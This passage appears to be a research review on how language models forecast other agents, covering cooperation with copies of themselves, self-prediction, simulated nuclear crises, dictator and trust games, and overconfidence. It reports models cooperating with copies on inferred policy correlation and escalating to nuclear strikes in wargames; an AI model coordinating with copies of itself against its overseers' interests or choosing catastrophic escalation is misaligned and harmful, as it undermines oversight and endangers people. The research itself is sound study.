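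Even models from the same developer can behave very differently across generations. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations of OpenAI models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. In coordination games, however, the 25 models behaved very similarly, so a model that assumed the others would choose as it did would have predicted their choices well.

### Why copies are a special case

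Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns an extra point whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy of the first, with the same instructions, it will probably make the same choice. The likely outcomes are 2 points each or 1 point each, so cooperation looks better.

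The relevant factor is policy correlation, the degree to which two agents make the same choice because they decide in the same way. Being the same model doesn't guarantee it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that GPT-4o switched more or less at random between cooperating and defecting. Two copies that each toss a fair coin match only half the time, so knowing one copy's choice doesn't help predict the other's. Copies can also differ in their instructions or in the software that turns the model into an agent.

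Philosophers disagree about whether a player should act on policy correlation. Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that would give the player most reason to expect a good outcome, so it favours cooperating with a copy. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects, and recommends defecting because the player's cooperation doesn't make the copy cooperate. On both theories, a player who defects should expect the copy to have defected too. The dispute is over whether the player should take this into account when choosing.

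*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for their similarity to the other player. In games that didn't mention similarity, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With the score, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores.

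Many models treated the score as the probability p that the other player would make the same choice. They also had to assume what the other player would do in the remaining cases, and most often they assumed defection. With the payoffs in the example above, cooperation then earns 2p on average and defection earns 1, so cooperation is better when p is above 50%. A few answers instead assumed that in those cases the other player would do the opposite of whatever the model did. Defection then earns p + 3(1 − p) on average, so cooperation is better only when p is above 75%.

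In their written reasoning, the models usually mentioned their own payoff and seldom the welfare of both players, so they seem to have cooperated because of what they expected the other player to do. Cooperation for this reason could become more common. The paper cites an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic found that more capable models tended to look more favourably on evidential decision theory.

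Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as they did with a correlated copy. Cuhel and colleagues conclude that apparent effects of self-recognition come from an inferred correlation between the players' policies, not from identity. A model that cooperates with its copies may therefore not be favouring them because they are copies.

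### Can models judge how similar they are?

An agent outside the laboratory may have to judge for itself how similar another player is, and models are bad at recognising which similarities matter. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* told five models where their similarity score came from. In some versions, it supposedly came from coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on whether two players will cooperate. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised such scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. People make similar mistakes. In an experiment the paper cites, people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

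In another experiment, each model read another model's answers and reasoning on a set of questions and rated how similar the two models were, without seeing its own answers. The ratings were never below 62%, and they were high even for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions that the models often answered differently. The ratings also depended more on the model giving them than on the model being rated.

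When the models played a prisoner's dilemma using their measured agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, they earned an average of 1.02 points, barely more than if everyone had defected. They earned 1.62 when they used their own ratings of how similar they were. Overrating their similarity helped because both sides did it. A model that overrated its similarity to GPT-5.4 mini, which always defected when given a stated score, would cooperate and be exploited.

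The models gave lower ratings when they saw the other model's decisions without its explanations. Perhaps a convincing explanation leads a model to assume that it would have answered the same way. The model would then be using the other player's choices to guess its own, which is the reverse of projection. But a model that overrates its similarity to others is also likely to assume too often that they will choose as it would.

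### Do models know their own behaviour?

To project its own choices onto another player accurately, a model has to identify what it would do in that player's position. This is easy when both players face the same decision, because the model can make that decision. But to forecast a seller, a model acting for a buyer has to predict how it would behave as the seller.

The models in *Strangers to Themselves* were poor at predicting their own behaviour, and did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. This was true whether they saw the exact test questions or only a description of the situation. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the model's real behaviour, across 12 model versions and nine sets of tests.

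| What the model sees | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The difference in the second row is small enough to be due to chance, so the general question was not clearly better. But the models' predictions about themselves also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). When models were given a record of their past behaviour, their predictions about themselves reached a correlation of only 0.19, while another model given the same record reached 0.28.

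The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, with a correlation of 0.53. One model's behaviour can therefore be a good guide to another's, even though its self-reports are a poor one. How well this works varies greatly between tests. Models mostly found the same subjects hard, but on tests of whether agents follow policies, up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model.

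Models' predictions of their own behaviour were also too favourable. On six sets of tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models given a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They therefore did not project their favourable view of themselves onto other agents. However, these tests mostly concern honesty, bias and misuse, so they may be a poor guide to how well a model can predict its own moves in a game.

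Other research suggests that models do have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a researcher at Anthropic added the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The paper calls this ability "highly unreliable", and detecting an inserted concept is a different skill from predicting your own choices.

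The strongest evidence that models can predict their own behaviour comes from Binder and colleagues (2025), who trained models to predict features of their own responses and concluded that the models had privileged access to themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* used similar training on four models. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but not at predicting most of their other behaviour. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

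## Do language models expect too much aggression or too much cooperation?

The direction of the error depends on the model and the situation. In simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 underestimated escalation on average, while Gemini 3 Flash overestimated it. In experiments on sharing money, GPT-4 and GPT-4o overestimated how generous people would be.

### A nuclear crisis with three models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

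Each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's announcement or action until the turn was over. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number to measure escalation, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. The table shows some of the actions.

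| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 10 | Recall the ambassador and suspend agreements |
| 80 | Full-scale conventional assault |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

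The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A player who underestimated the opponent could therefore lose within a turn or two. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, whoever held more territory won. Eleven of the twelve ended in an outright win, and half were over well before the deadline.

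### How far off were the forecasts?

| Forecaster | Number of forecasts | Mean absolute error | Bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 190 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 280 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 180 | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, but its typical forecast was still off by 85 points, roughly the difference between recalling an ambassador and all-out conventional war.

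Each model's mean absolute error and bias together show how much of its error came from forecasts that were too low. For GPT-5.2, underestimates contributed 70 points and overestimates 27, which add up to its mean absolute error of 97 and differ by 43, the size of its bias. For Gemini, underestimates contributed 47 points and overestimates 102.

Payne also reports that GPT-5.2's underestimates of its opponents averaged 135 points, compared with 172 for Claude and 179 for Gemini. If those averages cover every underestimate, GPT-5.2's forecasts were too low about 52% of the time, roughly twice as often as Claude's (23%) and Gemini's (26%).

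The paper's main text presents these errors as results from the open-ended games, but the appendix says they cover the whole tournament. The number of forecasts supports the appendix. Two players made 658 forecasts over the tournament's 329 turns, which is close to the table's total of about 650. The open-ended games, which lasted 21.6 turns on average, would have produced only about 390.

GPT-5.2's average action was 78 in games without a deadline and 200 in games with one. An average over all the games can't show whether the forecasts also changed direction.

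### Failures under deadlines

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. In four of those eight games, its opponents badly underestimated it just before it escalated.

| Scenario and turn | Forecaster | Forecast | What GPT-5.2 chose | Points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race for mineral deposits, turn 15 of 15 | Claude | Full-scale conventional assault (80) | Tactical nuclear strike (450) | 370 |
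| Military standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude | Nuclear test as a warning (250) | Threat to major cities (850) | 600 |
| Threat of regime change, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini | All-out conventional war (100) | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | 625 |
| Fear of a first strike, turn 5 of 15 | Gemini | Nuclear threat against military forces (350) | Final warning before nuclear war (950) | 600 |

Claude was close to total victory in the standoff. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without following through, and Claude took this as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking". Gemini came closer to seeing the danger, noting that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast a lesser move.

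These forecasts had some basis in GPT-5.2's record. It usually did what it announced, and when it didn't, it more often did less than it had announced than more. But its opponents didn't account for how its incentives had changed by the last turn of the race for minerals, when GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was behind and had no future turn in which to recover.

The deadline may not be the only cause. Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario. The game about a first strike ended ten turns before its deadline. Its briefing said that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. That could explain GPT-5.2's escalation even without a time limit.

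### Did GPT-5.2 project its own restraint?

Payne interprets one of GPT-5.2's mistakes as projection. At low levels of escalation, Claude mostly did what it had announced, but it went further than announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", meaning that Claude either misjudged how others would see its moves or couldn't control its own escalation. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 could not imagine that Claude was exceeding its announcements on purpose, because GPT-5.2 itself valued consistency.

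Another of GPT-5.2's comments weakens this interpretation. Later in a game with a similar scenario, it wrote that Claude would use its "discretion to jump rungs when it suits them", which describes a deliberate choice. GPT-5.2 could also have been wrong about why Claude broke its word and still have forecast that Claude would do it again.

The models' average actions allow a rougher but more direct test. In the open-ended games, Claude averaged 187, Gemini 183 and GPT-5.2 only 78. With a deadline, all three averaged between 180 and 200. Suppose each model had always forecast that its opponent would take the model's own average action for that kind of game. The table estimates the resulting bias, assuming each model's average was the same against every opponent.

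| Forecaster | Estimated bias from pure projection | Actual bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | about 40 too low | 43 too low |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 45 too high | 6 too high |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 10 too high | 55 too high |

Projection would explain GPT-5.2's bias almost exactly, but not the biases of the other two models. Claude clearly learned or assumed that GPT-5.2 would be more restrained than itself, and something other than projection must account for most of Gemini's overestimates. Even for GPT-5.2, the match doesn't prove projection, because a model that expects restraint from everyone, whatever it would do itself, could have the same bias.

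### Did the models know how well they were forecasting?

The models labelled each forecast as high, medium or low confidence and rated their own forecasting ability. Payne doesn't report how often the forecasts at each level came true, so the results don't show whether the models were well calibrated.

The paper quotes some of the models' self-assessments, which often had little effect on their play. Claude wrote that it might be underrating the risks of further escalation, then threatened its opponent's cities in the same turn. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait". GPT-5.2 wrote that it could judge its own uncertainty but had not used this to improve its predictions.

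GPT-5.2 was a fairly good forecaster by the standards of this tournament. Its mean absolute error was only 12 points larger than Claude's, yet Claude won every open-ended game against other models and GPT-5.2 won none. Poor forecasts alone are unlikely to explain that difference. In one passage, Payne says GPT-5.2 forecast its opponents' aggression precisely and chose restraint anyway.

### How reliable are these errors?

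The size of an error depends heavily on where it falls on the scale. Confusing two neighbouring nuclear options can produce an error of 150 points, about as much as confusing economic sanctions (30) with moving nuclear weapons forward (175), which are nine steps apart. A few large errors can therefore dominate the average. The 11% of GPT-5.2's forecasts that were at least 200 points too low account for at least 22 of its 43 points of bias.

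A sensible forecaster could also appear biased because the models had to name a single action. Suppose an opponent launches a conventional assault (80) nine times out of ten and threatens cities (850) once. The assault is always the most likely action, but the average is 157, so a player who always predicts the assault is 77 points too low on average. Counting errors in steps, or asking for a probability for each option, would avoid this problem.

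Random accidents made the forecasts look even worse. Whenever a player chose an action of 125 or above, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of raising it by one to three steps. This happened 46 times. In the last two games in the table of failures, accidents turned GPT-5.2's choices into all-out nuclear war, and Payne compares Gemini's forecasts with that outcome rather than with what GPT-5.2 chose. If all the errors were measured this way, and each accident added 200 points, accidents alone would make the average forecast look 14 points too low.

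The models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this a case of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. When a model's own action was an accident, it had that information but never told its opponent.

It was reasonable for the models to treat accidents as a possible explanation. Players' actions exceeded their announcements by 50 points or more about 105 times, and every accident raised an action by at least 50 points. If the 105 cases include accidents, up to 44% of these apparent betrayals could have been unintended.

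The tournament was also small. Each model made 180 to 280 forecasts but played only 13 games, and forecasts within a game are not independent, because a player who misreads an opponent may repeat the mistake for many turns. GPT-5.2 made about 80 of its forecasts in a single game against itself, in which neither side went above 125. If its errors in that game cancelled out, its other forecasts were about 60 points too low on average.

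Payne doesn't compare the models with any simple rule, such as forecasting that the opponent will repeat its last action. In games where players changed their actions slowly, this rule might do better than all three models. Payne has put the results online, so other researchers could check this.

Finally, the models were forecasting the behaviour of fictional human leaders, but other language models chose those leaders' actions. State Alpha's briefing described the opposing leader as erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, while State Beta's described one desperate not to look weak. Expecting restraint from a human leader is reasonable, because no great power has ever used nuclear weapons in a crisis with another, but the language models used them in 95% of the games.

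### Simulating human experts

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show how well people would have forecast the same opponents. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people and language models managed the same crisis but didn't play against each other. The 214 human players, all national security experts, worked in 48 teams advising the US president during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. In the first stage, they set the rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and they had to plan a response.

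GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams of players. The researchers told them to model human behaviour accurately but did not ask them to forecast what China would do, so their choices are in effect forecasts of what a team of experts would do.

The models erred in both directions. Lamparth and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. Writing out a longer discussion between the players before choosing made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more aggressive and closer to the real teams, but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the real teams. In the first stage, however, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire until the other side fired. *AI Arms and Influence* oversimplifies these results when it describes the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts.

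Language models overestimate aggression most clearly for teams that began with de-escalation. The table shows how often a team took aggressive action in the second stage.

| Who played | After aggressive action in the first stage | After de-escalation in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

After de-escalation, the models' figures are 8 to 21 percentage points higher than the human teams' figure. But there were only 48 human teams, so the true human figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%, and GPT-4 may not have been wrong.

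Lamparth and colleagues also described every player on some teams as a strict pacifist and every player on others as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in the models' choices. A forecast that both groups will act alike must be wrong about at least one of them. These are old models, and newer ones may be better at playing such characters.

### Predicting how much people give

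People tend to underestimate how many strangers will return money entrusted to them, but GPT-4 overestimated people's generosity in a simpler setting, the dictator game. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected the instructions from 108 dictator games played in 12 countries. They asked GPT-4 to imagine 1,000 people from the relevant country and estimate how many would make each choice.

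In one experiment, people could take as many of ten $1 bills as they liked and leave the rest for a stranger. GPT-4 estimated that of 1,000 people, 200 would keep everything, 300 would leave less than half, 350 would split the money equally, 100 would leave more than half, and 50 would leave it all. If the people in the "less than half" and "more than half" groups are spread evenly over the possible amounts, the average gift is 37.5% of the money.

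Across the 94 standard games, GPT-4 predicted that people would give away 42.4% of the money on average, but they gave 30.6%. It overestimated their generosity in 74 games. Capraro and colleagues could also compare the full range of choices for 41 of the 94 games.

| Choice | GPT-4's forecast | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| Give half | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| Give everything | 21.6% | 8.5% |

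GPT-4 expected far too many people to give everything and too few to be either selfish or fair, rather than just expecting everyone to be a little kinder. The extra people it expected to give everything would be enough to raise the average gift by 13 percentage points, slightly more than the whole overestimate.

The error was larger in some variants of the game. When people could also take money from the other player, they took more than they gave, for an average gift of −16.7%, whereas GPT-4 predicted +17.6%. In an all-or-nothing version, the share of people who acted generously depended on the verb that described the choice, ranging from 5% for "boost" to 29% for "steal". GPT-4 correctly expected people to be most generous when the selfish choice was to "steal", but its forecasts were far too high for both verbs, at 36.8% for "boost" and 55% for "steal".

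Some of these experiments may have been in GPT-4's training data, but this doesn't seem to have helped. The overestimate was still there when Capraro and colleagues looked only at studies available before 2021. They also tested Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing, which often misunderstood the question.

*A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025) also tests GPT-4o and reports the same error for both GPT models, which underestimated self-interest and overestimated altruism. The researchers call this an "optimistic bias".

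Newer models may be less biased. Judging by the distances that Huang and colleagues measured, the leading models of 2026 typically forecast the average human answer to within 10 points. GPT-4's forecasts were off by almost 12 points in the standard dictator games. But the newer figures are averages over several games, so a model could still greatly overestimate how much people give.

The recipient in a dictator game can't respond, so the game tests forecasts of what people want separately from what they expect of each other. For the same reason, it provides little evidence about whether a model would overestimate cooperation from an opponent who has something to fear or gain.

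### Trusting a partner

In the trust game, a player's decision depends on how they expect their partner to respond. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had language models play ten rounds with a programmed partner. The model received $10 each round and chose how much to send. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner returned none, half or all of it, depending on the version. Sending money is therefore profitable only if the partner returns more than a third of the tripled amount.

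The researchers told the models to maximise profit, to seek risk or to be helpful. The table shows what some of them earned, as a percentage of what they could have earned if they had known the partner's rule from the start. The last two rows show what two fixed strategies would earn.

| Player | Instruction | Partner returns nothing | Partner returns half | Partner returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
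| o1-mini | Maximise profit | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| o3-mini | Maximise profit | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Maximise profit | 93% | 90% | 75% |
| o3-mini | Seek risk | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Seek risk | 57% | 99% | 98% |
| Always sends nothing | – | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Always sends $10 | – | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When told to maximise profit, o1-mini earned exactly as much as a player who never sends anything. With the most generous partner, o3-mini earned only slightly more, which means it sent about $10 in total over ten rounds. If these moves were best responses, both models expected the partner to return less than a third. In one explanation, o1-mini treated the ten rounds as a "one-shot game" and assumed the partner would keep everything.

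Playing this way also kept the models from discovering their mistake. The prompt told them how much the partner had returned in earlier rounds, but the partner could not return anything if they had sent nothing. DeepSeek-R1 proposed sending a small amount first to see what would happen.

When told to seek risk, o3-mini switched from sending almost nothing to sending everything, even to a partner who never returned any money. This doesn't mean it had become more optimistic, because a player who likes risk may send money without expecting to get it back. After a few rounds, o3-mini also had plenty of evidence that this partner would return nothing. We can infer o3-mini's forecast from its moves only when it was trying to earn as much as possible.

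Many studies of cooperation record models' moves but not their forecasts. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games in English and Vietnamese. The language of the prompt sometimes affected behaviour as much as the choice of model did. But the researchers recorded only moves, so the results don't show that the models' forecasts changed.

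### Is it the model or the setting?

Models can err in opposite directions in the same setting. In the same kinds of crisis and under the same rules, GPT-5.2 expected too little escalation and Gemini 3 Flash expected too much. Their opponents differed, since neither model played six games against itself, but the rough test of projection suggests that Gemini's overestimates were too large for its mix of opponents to explain.

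The same model can also err in opposite directions in different settings. GPT-4o expected people to give away too much money, but the experts it simulated were more aggressive than real ones after a long discussion. Gemini overestimated its opponents on average, but underestimated GPT-5.2 by 600 points or more in two decisive turns. It is therefore misleading to call a model "optimistic" or "pessimistic" about others without specifying who they are and what is at stake.

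The evidence doesn't show whether expecting too much aggression or expecting too much cooperation matters more. In the crisis games, models forecast the behaviour of language models playing human leaders, while in the dictator games they forecast the behaviour of real people. The two sets of experiments also used different models and scales. A better test would have the same models forecast the same human players in a crisis game, a trust game and a dictator game, giving a probability for each possible action.

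Until then, correcting a model's forecasts using a bias measured elsewhere would be risky. Adding 43 points to each of GPT-5.2's forecasts would remove its average error in Payne's tournament. But in its long game against itself, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the same correction could easily have made a peaceful opponent look like a threat.

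## Are language models overconfident about their forecasts and their chances?

Language models usually overestimate both their chance of being right and their chance of winning. It is less clear whether they are also too sure of what an opponent is doing, because few experiments compare a model's stated probabilities with the opponent's actual behaviour. In most of the experiments that do, the models were too certain.

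### Overrating their own answers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave five models 10,000 yes-or-no questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. A program built the questions by combining facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The researchers also gave 2,000 of the questions to people online, ten per person.

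The last two columns of the table come from straight lines that the researchers fitted to the answers.

| Who answered | Correct | Average confidence | Correct when 100% sure | Correct when 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 43% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 80% | 54% |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 86% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 83% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 65% | 58% |
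| People | 66% | 70% | 81% | about 76% |

The models overestimated their accuracy by 22 to 59 percentage points, while people overestimated theirs by only 4. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. GPT-3.5 was less accurate than a coin toss, yet its average confidence was 94%.

When they were completely sure, people and GPT-4o were equally overconfident, and each was right about 80% of the time. At 90% confidence, however, GPT-4o was right only 54% of the time. People became better calibrated as they grew less sure, and when they put their chances at 50%, they were right slightly more often than that. As confidence fell, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened for every model except Llama 3.2.

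Sun and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little fail to notice how little they know. GPT-4o did become less confident on the questions it was more likely to get wrong, but not nearly enough. A user who knew this could treat "90% sure" as hardly better than a guess, though confidence explained only 7% of the variation in whether GPT-4o was right.

People and models were also unsure about different questions, and the correlation between their average confidence levels was only 0.08. In a second experiment, people saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose by 6 to 7 points, but their overconfidence rose by 4 points, or by 8 if they also saw how confident the model was.

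These questions are all about facts, and none involves an opponent. A model that is overconfident about facts may not be as overconfident about another player's moves.

### Expecting to win

A debate is closer to a game, because a debater's chance of winning depends on what the other side does. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated each other on policy questions over three rounds. After each round, both debaters privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. The average rating rose from 72.9% after the first round to 77.7% after the second and 83.3% after the third.

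One side wins and the other loses, so the average chance of winning is 50%. The debaters' ratings were therefore about 23 points too high at first and 33 points too high at the end. This calculation doesn't depend on who won, which is useful because debates are hard to judge reliably.

The rise in confidence is itself an error. As a debate goes on, a well-calibrated debater should become more confident when it is ahead and less confident when it is behind. These changes should cancel out across the two sides, leaving average confidence at 50%. Instead, the models became more overconfident as they saw more of their opponents' arguments.

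The models' average rating of their own chance of winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2% even when they debated copies of themselves, where neither side could have been the better debater. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the ratings began at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%.

Human debaters are also overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen put their average estimate of their own chance of winning at 65%, which is 15 points too high. This error is smaller than the models', but the people took part in different debates, so the comparison is only rough.

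A model can rate its chances of winning a debate too highly because it overrates its own speech, underrates its opponent's, or misjudges what will persuade the judge. The models may also have kept acting as advocates when they gave their ratings, even though the ratings were private. To separate these explanations, a researcher could ask each model to rate both speeches without telling it which was its own.

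Overrating one's rank among others is also difficult to test in a language model. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) adapts the human experiments by Moore and Healy by having a model answer questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and state its confidence in each role. It measures overrated rank as the difference between the model's overconfidence for these characters and its overconfidence for itself. But the model plays all the characters, so the result depends on how it portrays a layman as well as on how it rates itself. Kim's evidence from the beauty contest is also indirect, because the models never stated a rank.

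### Deciding whether to compete

A player who is too confident of winning may enter contests that aren't worth entering. Suppose two agents can each pay $60 to compete for a $100 prize. With an even chance of winning, each should expect to lose $10. But if each puts its chance at 73%, as the debaters did after the first round, both expect to gain $13, so both enter and together pay $120 for a $100 prize.

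In the experiments by Camerer and Lovallo, people entered markets too often because they misjudged how good the other entrants were. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) is a partial counterpart for language models. It offered models a series of contracts for tasks they might fail. For each contract, a model predicted its chance of success and decided whether to accept. The models could see their results on earlier tasks, and the experiment was designed so that they had failed half of them.

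Every model remained overconfident and still put its chance of success above 50% after failing half the time. But by the ninth contract, many of the larger models were accepting far fewer contracts than at the start, although their predictions had fallen only a little. The paper attributes this to risk aversion. For example, a risk-averse model might accept a contract only if it estimates its chance of success to be at least 70%. If its estimate then falls from 75% to 65%, it will start refusing contracts that it used to accept.

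Profits rose sharply for GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models, mainly because the models took on less work. They had become only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. Their decisions were sensible given their predicted chances of success, but those predictions were too high, so the decisions were still not the best available. A researcher who saw only the refusals might wrongly conclude that the models had learned how often they fail.

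In the contracts, unlike in market entry, the models' success depended on the difficulty of the task and not on rivals. The debates suggest that models would enter contests of skill too often, but the contracts suggest that caution might keep some of them out. A direct test would repeat Camerer and Lovallo's experiment with language models and also ask each model how it expects to rank. The answers would help to show whether models misjudge the number of rivals or the rivals' skill.

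### How sure are models about an opponent?

Testing whether a model is overconfident in its forecasts about an opponent requires stated probabilities and a way to check them. Even broad tests of rationality often measure confidence and strategic play separately. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers both, but it measures overconfidence by comparing a model's confidence with its own test performance, and it judges play in the beauty contest by how close it comes to the Nash equilibrium. Neither score measures how sure the model was about the other players.

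The chess variant in which each side has a secret royal piece provides a more direct test. Joshi scored the models' forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the forecast came true, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. In the first batch of games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's forecasts about the pieces it captured scored 0.145. A player who gave all of the opponent's remaining pieces the same probability would have scored 0.020. Almost all of the difference came from captures where the model had given the piece a probability of at least 50%.

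Joshi also scored the forecasts on all turns, to avoid the selection effect in the captures. After Joshi excluded the opening moves, when the rules reveal the answer, these forecasts were also significantly worse than assigning equal probabilities.

Joshi also tested other ways of predicting where the royal piece was, including a purpose-built program with access to the game's internal state, and none reliably beat equal probabilities. More reasoning was therefore unlikely to help the model find the piece. The right forecast was close to equal probabilities, and the model's mistake was to favour a few candidates confidently.

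The royal piece is a hidden fact about the opponent, whereas a forecast usually concerns the opponent's next move. The hide-and-seek experiments by Xie and colleagues cover forecasts of moves. Their baseline is a constant forecast of 50%, which reflects no knowledge of what the opponent will do. A forecaster can do worse than this baseline only by favouring the wrong outcome or by being much too confident.

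A little algebra shows how much too far. Let d be the distance of a forecast from 50%, and e the distance of the true probability from 50%, with a minus sign for anything below 50%. The squared error is (d − e)² for the forecast and e² for the constant. The forecaster does worse than the constant when

average of d² > 2 × average of d × e

Now multiply every d by the same number s, which pulls the forecasts back towards 50% if s is below 1. The error is smallest when

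s = (average of d × e) / (average of d²)

If the forecaster did worse than the constant, s must be below one half, which means the best correction of this kind would move every forecast more than halfway back to 50%. The forecasts were therefore too extreme for the information they contained.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, failed this test. Xie and colleagues took its forecasts from the probabilities it assigned to generating each of the two possible answers. These forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.168, compared with 0.052 for the constant forecast. Training the model on examples of good play reduced its error only to 0.131.

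The much stronger GPT-5.4 had trouble with the harder task of estimating what the opponent expected the player to do. Over 24 recorded games, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.013 for a constant forecast of 50%. The opponents' real expectations were mostly close to an even split, and GPT-5.4's estimates were more definite than the record justified. When it played the seeker against the most sophisticated opponent, its forecasts of the opponent's next move were also less accurate than a constant 50%.

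A model can also become more confident in a forecast without new evidence. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* describes games against a tit-for-tat player, who copies the other side's previous move. As rounds of mutual defection built up, the model increasingly mistook this player for one who always defects. Both kinds of player respond to defection with defection, so more of these rounds gave no evidence of which kind the model faced and should not have changed its estimate.

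These experiments use programmed opponents and only a few models. Payne's crisis games could add several hundred forecasts of other language models' moves, if someone checked the forecasting models' confidence labels against the outcomes.

### Are newer models better calibrated?

Some newer models appear better calibrated about opponents, but the samples are tiny. Joshi compared five set-ups in the chess variant, again counting only captures of pieces that the model had given a probability of at least 50%.

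| Model | Captures of the royal piece | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 2% | 0% to 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14% | 4% to 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 29% | 15% to 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with more room to reason | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 50% | 22% to 79% |

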